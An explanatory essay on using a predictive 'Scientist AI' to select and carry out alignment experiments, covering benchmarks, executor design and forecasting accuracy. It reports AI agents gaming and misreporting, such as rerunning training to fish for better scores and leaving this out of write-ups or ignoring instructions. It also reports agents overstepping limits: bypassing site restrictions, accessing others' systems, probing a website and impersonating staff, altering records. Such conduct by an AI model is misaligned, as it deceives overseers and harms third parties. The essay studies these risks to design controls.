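An agent can avoid this outcome by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, with an even chance that this step never comes. If rewards lose a tenth of their weight at each step, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875 on average, so the agent should try it. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever give a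 reward falls below 1 percent. Another try is then worth less than 0.46, so a sensible agent stops trying. If the action would have given rewards from step 200, the agent may never find out.

They also propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. The more information Mentee expects to gain, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. The proof assumes that the mentor's behavior is among the possibilities Mentee considers from the start. Safety also depends on the mentor avoiding the outcomes people fear.

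A program that ranks 20 fine-tuning runs doesn't need to succeed in every conceivable world, so the theorem doesn't imply that it will fail. But the theorem does imply that safe exploration leaves some things unlearned, and somebody has to decide what those things will be.

### Tampering with the source of information

A curious system might also raise its measured gain without learning anything. Suppose the executor enters results in a spreadsheet, and the system gets credit for how far the entropy falls after each entry. If the system itself types "does not flatter" into the first row, the probability of the praise explanation rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the system gets credit for 0.531 bits, whatever the new copy does.

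A gain forecast before an experiment is harder to inflate than one measured afterward. If the predictor's input shows that a proposal includes typing in a fixed result, that result has a probability of 1 under both explanations, so the expected gain is zero. So it matters whether anyone trains the choosing system on gains measured after real experiments. The 2025 recipe trains it on simulated results instead.

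Forecasts protect less well when the question is about the future. A lab that wants to know which future models will flatter could become certain by changing its training pipeline so that they all do. The two versions of the information-gain formula agree about a fixed fact but give different results here. A rule based on the first version would reward the change because the entropy falls a long way, but a rule based on the second would not, because future models no longer vary and the experiment's result therefore contains no information about them. Gwern lists a similar problem among those that the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised about oracles, which is that an AI can make questions about the world easier to answer by simplifying or controlling it.

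Bengio and colleagues would rule tampering out of experiments and leave the AI's own computations out of the imagined world, but this creates two problems. Someone has to define tampering, and the boundary isn't always obvious, as with the old logs that some of Albert's agents looked for. The imagined world also has to be consistent with the data. Calculating a conditional probability involves dividing by the probability of the premise, so if the data rule the premise out, the result is zero divided by zero, and every answer is equally correct. The 2025 paper's remedy is to reject questions whose premise is impossible or extremely improbable.

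Forbidding the predictor to reason about its own computations would also limit its use for alignment research, because it couldn't help rank experiments that test its own honesty.

### Keeping the choice outside the predictor

The most direct option is to write a fixed acquisition rule in ordinary code. A script gets probabilities from the predictor, applies the formula and prints a ranking. Anyone can read the script and see how it ranks experiments. But the rule stays as crude as it was when written. It will favor experiments that yield information nobody needs, and it will ignore harm unless someone adds a term for it.

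People can also write the menu of tests themselves. A choice among 20 tests contains at most log₂(20), or about 4.3 bits, which leaves little room for hidden steering, while a page of free text can contain thousands of bits. Cohen and colleagues argue that a human mentor may never try some very dangerous sequence of actions, because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and yet fail to recognize the danger if a machine proposed it. By that reasoning, a list written by people can be safer than a veto over a list written by an AI. However, the lab gives up every test that its staff didn't think of, such as the one with warm replies to professional artists.

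Choosing one test at a time removes planning, which can greatly reduce the information gained. Suppose there is an even chance that the automatic grader works, and that a broken grader gives random answers. Running Test A without checking the grader then gains only 0.12 bits on average. If people check the grader first, Test A gains 0.531 bits half of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.27. A one-step rule would still skip the check, but researchers can get around this by listing "check the grader, then run Test A" as a single option, which leaves the planning to them.

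A lab that wants machine-written proposals can keep the generator separate from the estimator that judges them. The generator is the part of the 2025 design closest to being an agent, because its training favors proposals expected to yield a lot of information. However, it learns from simulated results and can only write text. Keeping it separate gives the lab another network to train and monitor.

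The lab should also avoid rewarding the generator for getting its proposals approved. *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, a post on the AI forum LessWrong, suggests that a tool tends to keep the search for the best answer separate from the search for the most effective way to present it. A generator trained on approvals would combine the two searches.

Finally, another copy of the Scientist AI can estimate the harm each proposal might do and block those above a threshold. A strict threshold would block reckless proposals, but also experiments that deliberately train a model to misbehave, from which alignment researchers often learn the most. The check can also miss a danger that the forecasts missed, because both come from the same kind of system. And it assesses proposals one by one, although Bengio and colleagues warned in 2026 that many individually acceptable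 outputs could add up to a larger effect.

All of these options rely partly on people paying attention. Gwern points out that users check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it. A researcher who has approved the top item every morning for six months may no longer be making a choice.

### What the 2026 safety argument covers

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* contains the most developed reply to the fear that a predictor could have hidden goals. Its main theorem puts a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. "Dangerous" has a precise meaning here. A filter withholds every answer that the predictor itself estimates to be too risky. The predictor is dangerous if the remaining answers would still raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with giving no answers at all. The theorem is:

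chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

When randomly initialized networks are sorted into groups with similar training error, R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous network is at most one in a million.

Given C and R, the proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends on whether both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and serious harm requires it to misjudge 100 critical replies for each of 100 users. If 1 percent of networks made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

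Independence is a strong assumption, and the paper stresses that its theorem doesn't make it. A single misunderstanding, such as failing to see that flattery can hurt a vulnerable person, might cause all 10,000 errors. The paper acknowledges that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors coincide with changes that hardly affect the training error.

The argument for a small C is that consequence invariance keeps training from directly favoring dangerous predictors, though training could still favor them by accident. Nobody can calculate C or R directly for a real network. Researchers could refute a claimed value of R by finding many dangerous predictors with similar training error, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that they are rare.

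The paper also gives a simpler argument that doesn't need C or R. With enough computation the predictor approaches the exact posterior, so if the exact posterior is safe behind the filter, the trained predictor will eventually be safe too. The argument doesn't show that the predictor is safe before then.

Within a single training run, this reasoning partly covers data that people gather by acting on the predictor's own forecasts. The dataset is fixed during the run, so the predictor gains nothing from answers that would lead people to collect convenient data. In an appendix on experiments and tool use, Bengio and colleagues state that their analysis does not cover training the predictor through live interaction with feedback on the results.

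Selecting experiments over several years is a different case. Suppose version 1 ranks the tests, people run the 500 it ranks highest, and the results go into the dataset for version 2. Version 2 still trains on fixed data, but version 1 helped decide what they are. The safety argument assumes that the dataset is neutral evidence, meaning that nobody has put it together to produce a harmful posterior. The authors think such selection would be difficult to arrange and very unlikely to happen by accident, and they leave deliberate attacks through data selection out of scope. So the theorem can apply to each version separately if its data are neutral, but it doesn't show that the data stay neutral over a long chain of versions.

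The more likely problem is that version 2 inherits a blind spot from version 1. If version 1 ranks every test of the nervous-beginner explanation last, version 2 will have no data about that explanation either and may overlook it too. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes caused by missing data.

The argument also leaves out larger systems built around the predictor. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), separate code that people can audit handles actions such as searching or using tools. According to the same announcement, the argument does not cover the safety of more capable agentic systems, and LawZero is now researching such extensions.

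### Words and risks

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an agent. The 2025 paper contrasts a chess engine, which has a goal, with a classifier, which may not. Critics point out that a classifier trained to rate chess moves would become a chess player if someone played the moves it rated highest. By that reasoning, a predictor, a formula and a lab that runs the experiments with the highest scores together make an agent that seeks knowledge. A lab with no AI would also be such an agent, so we can infer little about danger from the label.

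A more useful test is whether the outputs would change if people planned to use them differently. Suppose the lab announces that it will run the lowest-ranked experiment first. An agent trying to gain information would reverse its ranking to get the same experiment run first. An honest predictor would give the same probabilities, so the script would print the same ranking. The test is less reliable when a forecast affects the outcome it predicts, because an honest answer may then depend on who will read it.

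Other objections concern what would happen in practice. *Tools want to become agents*, another LessWrong post, argues that when someone asks a planning tool for the best way to reach a goal, the best plan may be to use the AI itself as an agent, because it is its owner's most capable resource. If a lab asked a free-form generator for the cheapest way to separate praise from forgetting, "give this system control of the GPU cluster for a month" might be a good answer. A menu written by people would include that option only if someone added it.

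Defenders and critics of the Scientist AI tend to agree that agency comes in degrees, and that a system is more likely to become a dangerous agent if its training rewards real outcomes, spans long periods and ties the system closely to the world. They disagree about whether the proposed safeguards would still hold for a system far more capable than people, and no experiment has settled the question.

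Whether the predictor counts as an agent is mostly a question of wording when a readable script ranks 20 human-written tests and people approve each run. The risk becomes real once a system writes its own proposals, plans months ahead and learns from which of its past proposals produced useful results. A company that retrains its proposal generator on the information each real experiment yielded is rewarding it for effects in the world, even if the generator can only write text.

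## Who carries out the experiments?

After researchers choose Test A, the training run on drawing-course replies without the praise, an executor has to train the model and measure the result. The predictor's safety properties don't carry over to the executor. If a lab uses a harmless predictor to rank experiments and then has a general AI agent run the top one, it still has an agent working on its computers.

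### From a proposal to a result

"Fine-tune a fresh copy on the replies with the praise edited out" is precise enough for a forecast, but not for running the experiment. A full specification must also give the starting model, the number of copies, the training settings and the test to run on them afterwards, and it must define praise. "Lovely shading!" clearly counts, but "Your shading is better than last week's" is harder to classify because it is also feedback that a beginner can use.

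Removing the praise from the training data can also shorten it, which makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose the replies become a third shorter. The new copy then trains on a third less text than the flattering model did, and under the forgetting explanation, less training could mean less forgetting. If the copy doesn't flatter, the cause may be the missing praise or the smaller amount of text. The executor can avoid this by replacing each compliment with a neutral sentence of the same length. Even this small editing decision affects what the experiment tests.

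The next part is the code, which loads the starting model, trains it on the edited replies and saves the result. Researchers can mistake a bug in this code for a finding. For example, if the script loads the flattering model instead of the original one, it will run without an error message and produce a copy that flatters, which researchers would take as evidence for forgetting.

Once the run starts, someone or something has to watch the training error and stop the run if it goes wrong, to avoid wasting GPU-hours. To evaluate each copy, the executor asks it about perhaps 200 weak business plans and has a grader mark the flattering replies. The report should give each copy's share of flattering replies and any departures from the specification.

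### Four kinds of executor

| Step | People | Fixed script or sweep tool | Narrow AI tool | General coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Can question it and fill gaps | Accepts only settings that someone listed in advance | Accepts one kind of request | Can fill gaps, perhaps without mentioning it |
| Data | Slow, but may notice that the edited replies are shorter | Deletes words on a list | Edits replies in the way it has learned | Edits replies and writes its own checks |
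| Code | Hours or days of work | Already exists | Can supply short pieces | Writes and debugs it quickly |
| Launch and monitoring | Can stop a run that looks odd, if awake | Launches many runs and stops them at preset limits | Can flag an odd error curve | Can diagnose and restart a failed run |
| Evaluation | Expensive for thousands of answers | Collects and counts answers | Grades one kind of answer | Can build a new test |
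| Report | Can explain the result, but may be selective | Prints every number it records | Fills in a fixed form | Writes a full account, but may leave out failed runs |

Scripts can do more than the table may suggest. A sweep tool runs one training script repeatedly with different settings. Given five proportions of praise in the training data, four training speeds and three random starting points, it launches 60 runs without anyone making another decision. A lab that studies flattery for a year will probably repeat the same kind of fine-tuning many times, so it can write the script once and change only the data. But it can't use that script for a kind of experiment it didn't foresee when writing it.

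Narrow AI tools can take over some of the work that needs judgment. Bengio and colleagues (2025) list several ways to reduce the risk from an agent, including restricting its knowledge to one domain, narrowing its range of actions, and letting it plan only a short way ahead. A praise editor could meet all three conditions. It would know a lot about the wording of compliments and little about computers, it could only return edited text, and it would handle one reply at a time.

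One way to build such an editor is distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. A large model edits 2,000 replies, people correct the mistakes, and the lab trains the small model on the original replies paired with the corrected edits. The small model may pick up mistakes people missed, such as deleting useful feedback along with the praise. A lab could instead instruct a general model to edit replies, but that model would still be capable of many other things, so the lab would be relying entirely on the limits to its actions.

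General coding agents can handle the whole job, including the parts that nobody foresaw. The predictor could serve as a guardrail for them. Bengio and colleagues want it to estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm, and block the action if the probability is too high. In Test A, the guardrail might allow a command that starts the training script and block one that deletes old models to free disk space. It would have to cover every command, because a harmless proposal can lead to a harmful command.

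### Could the predictor write the code?

A predictor can produce a program even though it only outputs probabilities. An ordinary loop passes it the specification and the program so far, and the predictor returns the probability of each possible next word or symbol, assuming that the finished program meets the specification. The loop draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the program and repeats. Language models generate text in much the same way.

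The wording of the query's assumption affects the code. If the assumption is that a skilled programmer wrote the program, the loop will produce the kind of code that skilled programmers write, including their usual bugs. If the assumption is that the program is correct, the predictor has to work out what correct code would look like, which is harder.

Many different programs could meet the specification for Test A. If a lab draws one at random, the choice doesn't depend on what else the program does. The lab would lose this advantage if it drew 1,000 programs, ran them all and kept the one that reported the least flattery. One of them may have a bug that makes the grader mark every reply as honest, and the lab would be likely to keep that one.

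Someone also has to check the code. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one in five of the sampled programs is correct, and that an automatic test passes 95 percent of the correct programs and 10 percent of the faulty ones. A program that passes then has a 70 percent chance of being correct. A second check with the same error rates raises this to 96 percent, but only if its errors are independent of the first check's. If the lab uses the predictor to write the test and do the second check, one misunderstanding of the specification could affect both, and the chance might stay close to 70 percent.

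Tests also cover only what someone thought to test. A test that trains a model on ten replies and confirms that the script saves a file would miss a bug that loads the wrong starting model. A person can look for such mistakes by reading the code, which is realistic for 200 lines but not for 20,000. During these checks, the program should run only on a machine with no network connection.

If a program fails, the loop can put the error message into the next query and ask for a corrected version. Repeating this until the program works is the basic method of a coding agent, and it creates the kind of feedback loop that Bengio and colleagues want to avoid. A lab can limit the number of attempts and the commands available to the loop. It can also avoid training the predictor on whether its programs worked, and consequence invariance already rules out such training.

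### Testing a separate designer and executor

The benchmark *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on splitting the work. One model, the Researcher, designs experiments and interprets the results. Another, the Coder, implements and runs the experiments. The Coder was always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in the results should come from the designs.

The benchmark has eight tasks, including selecting training data, fine-tuning models and making models resist malicious prompts. In each task, the Researcher tries to reach the highest score with 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI. The whole attempt can take up to 120 hours.

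Jaffe and Sherburn illustrate the division of labor with a task they left out of the benchmark, in which the Researcher selects web text in nine languages for training a small model. In its first description, the Researcher asks for an equal amount of unfiltered text in each language, with text repeated where a language has too little, and lists the measurements to report. A monitoring model checks that the description leaves no research decisions to the Coder and doesn't dictate the code. The Coder then builds the dataset, trains and scores the model, and writes a report. A second monitor checks the report before the Researcher can read it.

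The Coder's rules address the problem of the shortened replies. If an important detail is missing, the Coder must mark the experiment as failed and explain what was unclear. It may not change the design, run extra variants, suggest next steps or interpret the results. The Researcher never sees the code but can follow the measurements during the run and ask another model about the Coder's progress.

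Even experts sometimes write incomplete descriptions. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with relevant research experience to act as Researchers and gave them the same Coder and budgets. The participants proposed about 49 experiments per attempt, and the monitor rejected between five and six of them. Three-quarters of the rejections were for missing details. The rejection rate was 69 percent lower in the last 10 GPU-hours than in the first 10, so people seem to have learned what the Coder needed.

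At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. A model's compute efficiency is the computing time the baseline needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed. If the baseline took 40 hours and the model took 20, the efficiency is 2.

| Designer | Compute efficiency | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 |
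| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

The final scores count the naive starting solution as 0 and the best expert's result as 1. Opus 5.5 reached the experts' level much faster than they did but ended only 14 percent higher. The 95 percent confidence interval for its efficiency is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results vary between tasks. An attempt with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including GPU time, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123, most of it salary. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

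To test whether splitting the roles makes a designer less effective, Jaffe and Sherburn also let Opus 4.8 do everything itself. Its efficiency was 0.84 with separate roles and 0.80 without them. The ratio is 1.05, with a confidence interval from 0.69 to 1.67, so they found no measurable difference but could have missed a fairly large one. The comparison also isn't exact, because the separate Coder used a lower reasoning setting.

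Splitting the roles raised the average model cost from $101 to $190 per attempt. Adding 40 GPU-hours at the benchmark's price of $2.50 an hour brings the totals to $201 and $290. The extra cost would probably matter less in a larger experiment, where most of the money goes on GPUs. The single agent did about three times as many training runs but scored its work about half as often. It was also slightly more likely to act on random variation in the validation score.

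### How far TasteVal applies to a predictor

The results support keeping the system that chooses experiments separate from the system that runs them. They don't show that a predictor could do the choosing, because most of the Researchers were agents that searched the web, kept notes, cancelled runs and planned over dozens of experiments. Bengio and colleagues argue that scientific discovery doesn't need agents trained by reinforcement learning if probabilities are turned into experimental designs, but TasteVal has no designer that works this way.

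The simpler setup that Jaffe and Sherburn used for the oldest models comes closest to using an AI that only predicts. The designer received the task and the history of results, and only wrote the next experiment description. In preliminary tests, OpenAI's o1 and o3 did equally well in this setup and in the full one. However, both models had an efficiency below 0.1 in the main test, so a stronger model might lose more from the restriction. Even the simpler designer still wrote free text to get a high score.

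Another variant suggests that forecasting can help a designer. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 generate at least 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) between experiments unless the current one finished first. The model then often wrote down a numerical forecast before seeing a result and listed the conditions for stopping a run. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the same model without this requirement, but cost 53 percent more. The confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. The model also searched the literature much more widely, which could explain any gain. The benchmark includes a separate test of forecasting, but doesn't use those forecasts to choose experiments.

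The tasks are also easier to judge than most questions in alignment because each has a quick and fairly precise score, whereas the company with the flattering model wants to know why something happened. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Among the models' 540 final solutions, Jaffe and Sherburn found many new combinations and some modifications of known methods, but no newly invented components, and the experts didn't invent any either.

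The models were worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. A designer who worked this way in Test A would train only one copy, see that it doesn't flatter, and conclude that praise was the cause.

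### Working code and misleading reports

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that both design and carry out experiments. The researchers gave an agent based on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about language model personas and one about detecting changes in tabular data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional money for GPUs. The papers' authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

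The agent did all of the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. It had tested its ideas on small datasets that were synthetic or hand-picked, then presented null results as real findings even though the tests were too weak to detect an effect. It also ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore, how often to get reviews and how long the paper could be. Ignoring instructions is the most serious of these faults in an executor, because a lab needs it to follow specifications, such as a requirement for ten copies.

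The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. There were also only two papers. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all of the same faults, so the faults probably don't come from one model or setup. The mistakes were mostly in design and judgment, which is consistent with using a similar agent only to carry out other people's designs.

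In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report faults that would matter even then. They work with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The group gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Sol's method trained more slowly than the human one, and after a correction for this it achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

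Both models repeated almost identical training runs to get a better score by chance. According to the transcripts, both recognized that this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye can't say whether the models meant to cheat, were confused or behaved incoherently, but the reports would mislead a reader in any case.

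Newer models had probably seen the human method in training, but still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly copying the method, which its report didn't mention. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several bad results. So a good idea from a predictor or a person may fail because the executor carries it out badly, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the idea was bad.

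Unreported repeats would also bias the predictor's data. Suppose an executor trains ten copies for Test A and reports only one that doesn't flatter. The reported measurement is genuine, and if it came from the only run, it would raise the probability of the praise explanation from 0.5 to 0.9. But if forgetting is the cause, each copy still has a 0.1 chance of not flattering, so the chance that at least one of the ten doesn't is about 0.65. The correct new probability for praise is only about 0.61. A predictor trained on the single reported result would be overconfident even if it applied Bayes' rule correctly.

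The lab can prevent this by having a script start the runs, count them and record every score, so that it doesn't rely only on the executor's report. TasteVal used similar controls: its server hid the test scores from the Researcher, and the Coder could not change the scoring script. An automatic auditor later looked for cheating and found none in the final solutions of Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. Jaffe and Sherburn credit this partly to careful instructions and task design. Their result suggests that tight limits can do a lot to prevent cheating, though an auditor can miss cheating.

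### Actions beyond the experiment

An agent can also do harm outside the experiment. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on their tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact in these cases but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

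The same thing could happen in Test A. Suppose the agent needs the original chat model, but the download site refuses the request because the lab has reached its daily limit. A person would probably wait or ask for a higher limit, but an agent that treats the refusal as a bug might look for a way around it.

Working on a closed machine removes most of these opportunities, if it really is closed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. The company's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four. A later search through 481 million found no others as severe.

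Those models were taking part in hacking tests with their usual safeguards switched off, so the cases don't show how often an agent would break into a system while fine-tuning a chat model. But alignment experiments can involve similar conditions, because researchers sometimes remove safeguards or deliberately train a model to misbehave. In October 2026, agents in another organization's alignment evaluation probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff but didn't reach any private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

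Some failures would stay inside the lab and be harder to notice. Anthropic has also published case studies on its Alignment Science Blog that include an agent that altered records, one that hid a code change and one that mislabeled a transcript. In Test A, an agent could mislabel a flattering reply as honest. The lab can guard against this by keeping the original answers where the agent can't edit them and having a person regrade a random sample.

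A fixed script is usually better than an agent for running routine fine-tuning. When the lab needs a new script, an agent can write it on an isolated machine, and a person can read it before a separate program runs it. This way, the agent has no access to the full GPU cluster or the final record of results.

### The time that execution takes

These precautions take time, and running experiments is already slow. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with 40 spent thinking and 60 running experiments. A predictor that makes the thinking ten times faster would cut it to 4 hours and the whole project to 64. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would still take 60 hours.

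Waiting for human approval can use up much of the time saved. If the project includes ten runs and each waits two hours for approval, the total rises from 64 hours to 84. The lab can reduce the delay by approving several runs at once, but then it can't use results from the earlier runs to improve the later ones.

In TasteVal, running the experiments took up an even larger share of the time. The median attempt by a model lasted 48 hours, and nearly all attempts used their full 40 GPU-hours. That leaves about 8 hours for thinking, writing code and waiting while the GPU was idle, so a designer and a coder that needed no time would have shortened the attempt by only about a sixth.

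Better choices can save more time. Opus 5.5 had a 2.3-fold advantage over the best experts. If the imaginary project's running time fell by the same factor, it would drop from 60 hours to about 26. Adding 4 hours of thinking, the project would take 30 hours instead of 64.

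## How accurately can AI models forecast machine learning experiments?

The calculations for the flattering model used made-up forecasts. In practice, a predictor would have to supply the forecasts. Several groups have compared language models' forecasts with the results of real machine learning experiments. The forecasts range from useless to very good, depending largely on how much the model knows about similar experiments.

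### Choosing between two ideas

The easiest forecast to score is a choice between two methods. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues collected pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training. A model read descriptions of both ideas and predicted which had done better on most of the source paper's benchmarks (standard tests). Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after the main model's training data ended, so that model could not have learned the answer in training.

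Without special training, GPT-4.1 picked the winner in 51.9 percent of the pairs, even with a search tool for older papers. Other leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, did about as well. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs with known winners, and its accuracy rose to 77 percent.

The model saw each pair in both orders and got no credit if it changed its answer. Random guessing each time would score only 25 percent under this rule, so a score near 50 percent may reflect some knowledge.

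The researchers recruited 25 experts in language processing and had five of them vote on each of 45 pairs. The experts' votes picked the winner in 22 pairs, and the fine-tuned system picked it in 29. Using only the best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, would have raised the experts' total to 27. On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, the system was right 21 times, which is only weak evidence because random guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time.

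*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports that small fine-tuned models match or beat the largest general models at comparing research ideas to predict which will succeed. For this task, training on past outcomes seems to matter more than model size.

Knowing which candidate would win doesn't tell a lab how much it would gain from the experiment, and forecasting a number is harder than picking a winner. In early trials for *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026), language models forecast exact scores so unreliably that the researchers built a system that only ranks candidates.

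### Forecasts with and without experimental records

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to forecast experimental results as numbers. They define a research world model as a language model that forecasts the result of a change to an AI system before anyone tries it. They gathered 2,653 experimental records from nine "research environments", each with a fixed starting model, dataset, budget and test. Each record describes one change, such as a new learning rate schedule, and the gain over the unchanged version. The experiments took 171,862 hours on H100 chips and covered pretraining (the first, largest stage of training), later training in math and coding, and ways of running a finished model faster.

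The forecaster, usually Claude Opus 5, gave its median estimate of the gain from each new change. Wang and colleagues scored the forecasts mainly by Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the forecast order of the experiments with the true order. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and -1 if one is the reverse of the other. If a forecaster ranks five experiments correctly except for swapping the top two, the rank correlation is 0.9.

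The table shows the results when the records came from the same environment as the new experiments. The nearest-neighbor method is a simple program that finds the most similar recorded changes and returns their median gain.

| Environment | Records supplied | New experiments | Opus 5 without records | Nearest neighbors | Opus 5 with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a small language model | 320 | 160 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
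| Pretraining a diffusion language model | 536 | 125 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Further training in math | 180 | 100 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning for coding | 34 | 115 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Running a model faster | 457 | 98 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Mean | | | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.77 |

The records helped in every environment, even when there were only 34. With them, Opus 5 also beat the nearest-neighbor method and a standard statistical regression everywhere. But the nearest-neighbor method did well in the first environment, so many of the new changes there probably resembled recorded ones. The high score of 0.90 may not carry over to a change unlike anything the lab has tried.

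Records from other environments helped less. For each of five pretraining environments, the researchers supplied 244 records from the other four and none from the environment itself. They also removed any record that closely matched one of the 71 changes to forecast. The mean rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73, though the uncertainty was large enough that forecasts for two of the five environments may not have improved. The predicted effect sizes improved less than the ranking, with the average error falling only from 0.0131 to 0.0122 bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

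Records from other environments can also mislead. One of the five environments, Nanochat, already used Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters during training. The nearest-neighbor method forecast that a variant of Muon would improve Nanochat by 0.018 bits per byte, because most similar changes had helped in the other environments. The variant made Nanochat worse by 0.036. Opus 5, without seeing any records, had forecast that the variant would make Nanochat worse by 0.035.

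Across all the Nanochat experiments, the nearest-neighbor method had a rank correlation of -0.17, slightly worse than a random order. Giving Opus 5 the same borrowed records raised its correlation from 0.57 to 0.71, presumably because it could take the different starting points into account. A lab studying flattery would need a forecaster that can do this, because removing praise from the training data may help a lot in a model that learned from warm replies and do nothing in one whose data contained no praise.

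### Forecasts without a track record

Often a lab has no records of similar experiments. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict results without such records. The researchers took eight small tasks from past competitions on the website Kaggle, such as recognizing dog breeds and detecting toxic comments. They had three language models propose changes to a working solution. They asked for improvements in half of the proposals, and in the other half for changes that looked sensible but would make the score worse. The same models then implemented their ideas and ran each one once.

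After the researchers excluded failed runs and unusable forecasts, 269 ideas remained. Five models forecast the score each idea would produce, given the existing code, its score, the idea and the exact edit to the code. To make score changes comparable across tasks, the researchers divided each one by the standard deviation (typical spread) of the changes on that task.

The main measure is R², the share of the variation in the forecasts that a straight-line relationship with the actual results explains. It runs from 0 to 1 and is the square of the correlation, so an R² of 0.49 means a correlation of 0.70. The slope in the table is how much the forecast rises, on average, when the actual change is one standard deviation larger.

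| Forecaster | R² | Slope | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

Even Kimi K3 did better than a forecaster that always answered "worse," which would have had the direction right at most about 57 percent of the time. Many of the mistakes involved tiny changes, whose direction may have been random. When the researchers excluded these changes, every model's accuracy rose.

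Accuracy varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for toxic comments but only 0.39 for dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on another. One dog-breed experiment tested a much stronger penalty on large parameters in part of the model. Opus 5.5 forecast that this would worsen the score by 1.29 standard deviations, but the score improved by 1.00. A model's good record on one kind of experiment is therefore little reason to trust its forecasts on another.

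Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically forecast an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations. An ideal forecaster with limited information would also underestimate large effects, because some of the largest results are surprising or lucky, and it couldn't know beforehand which ones.

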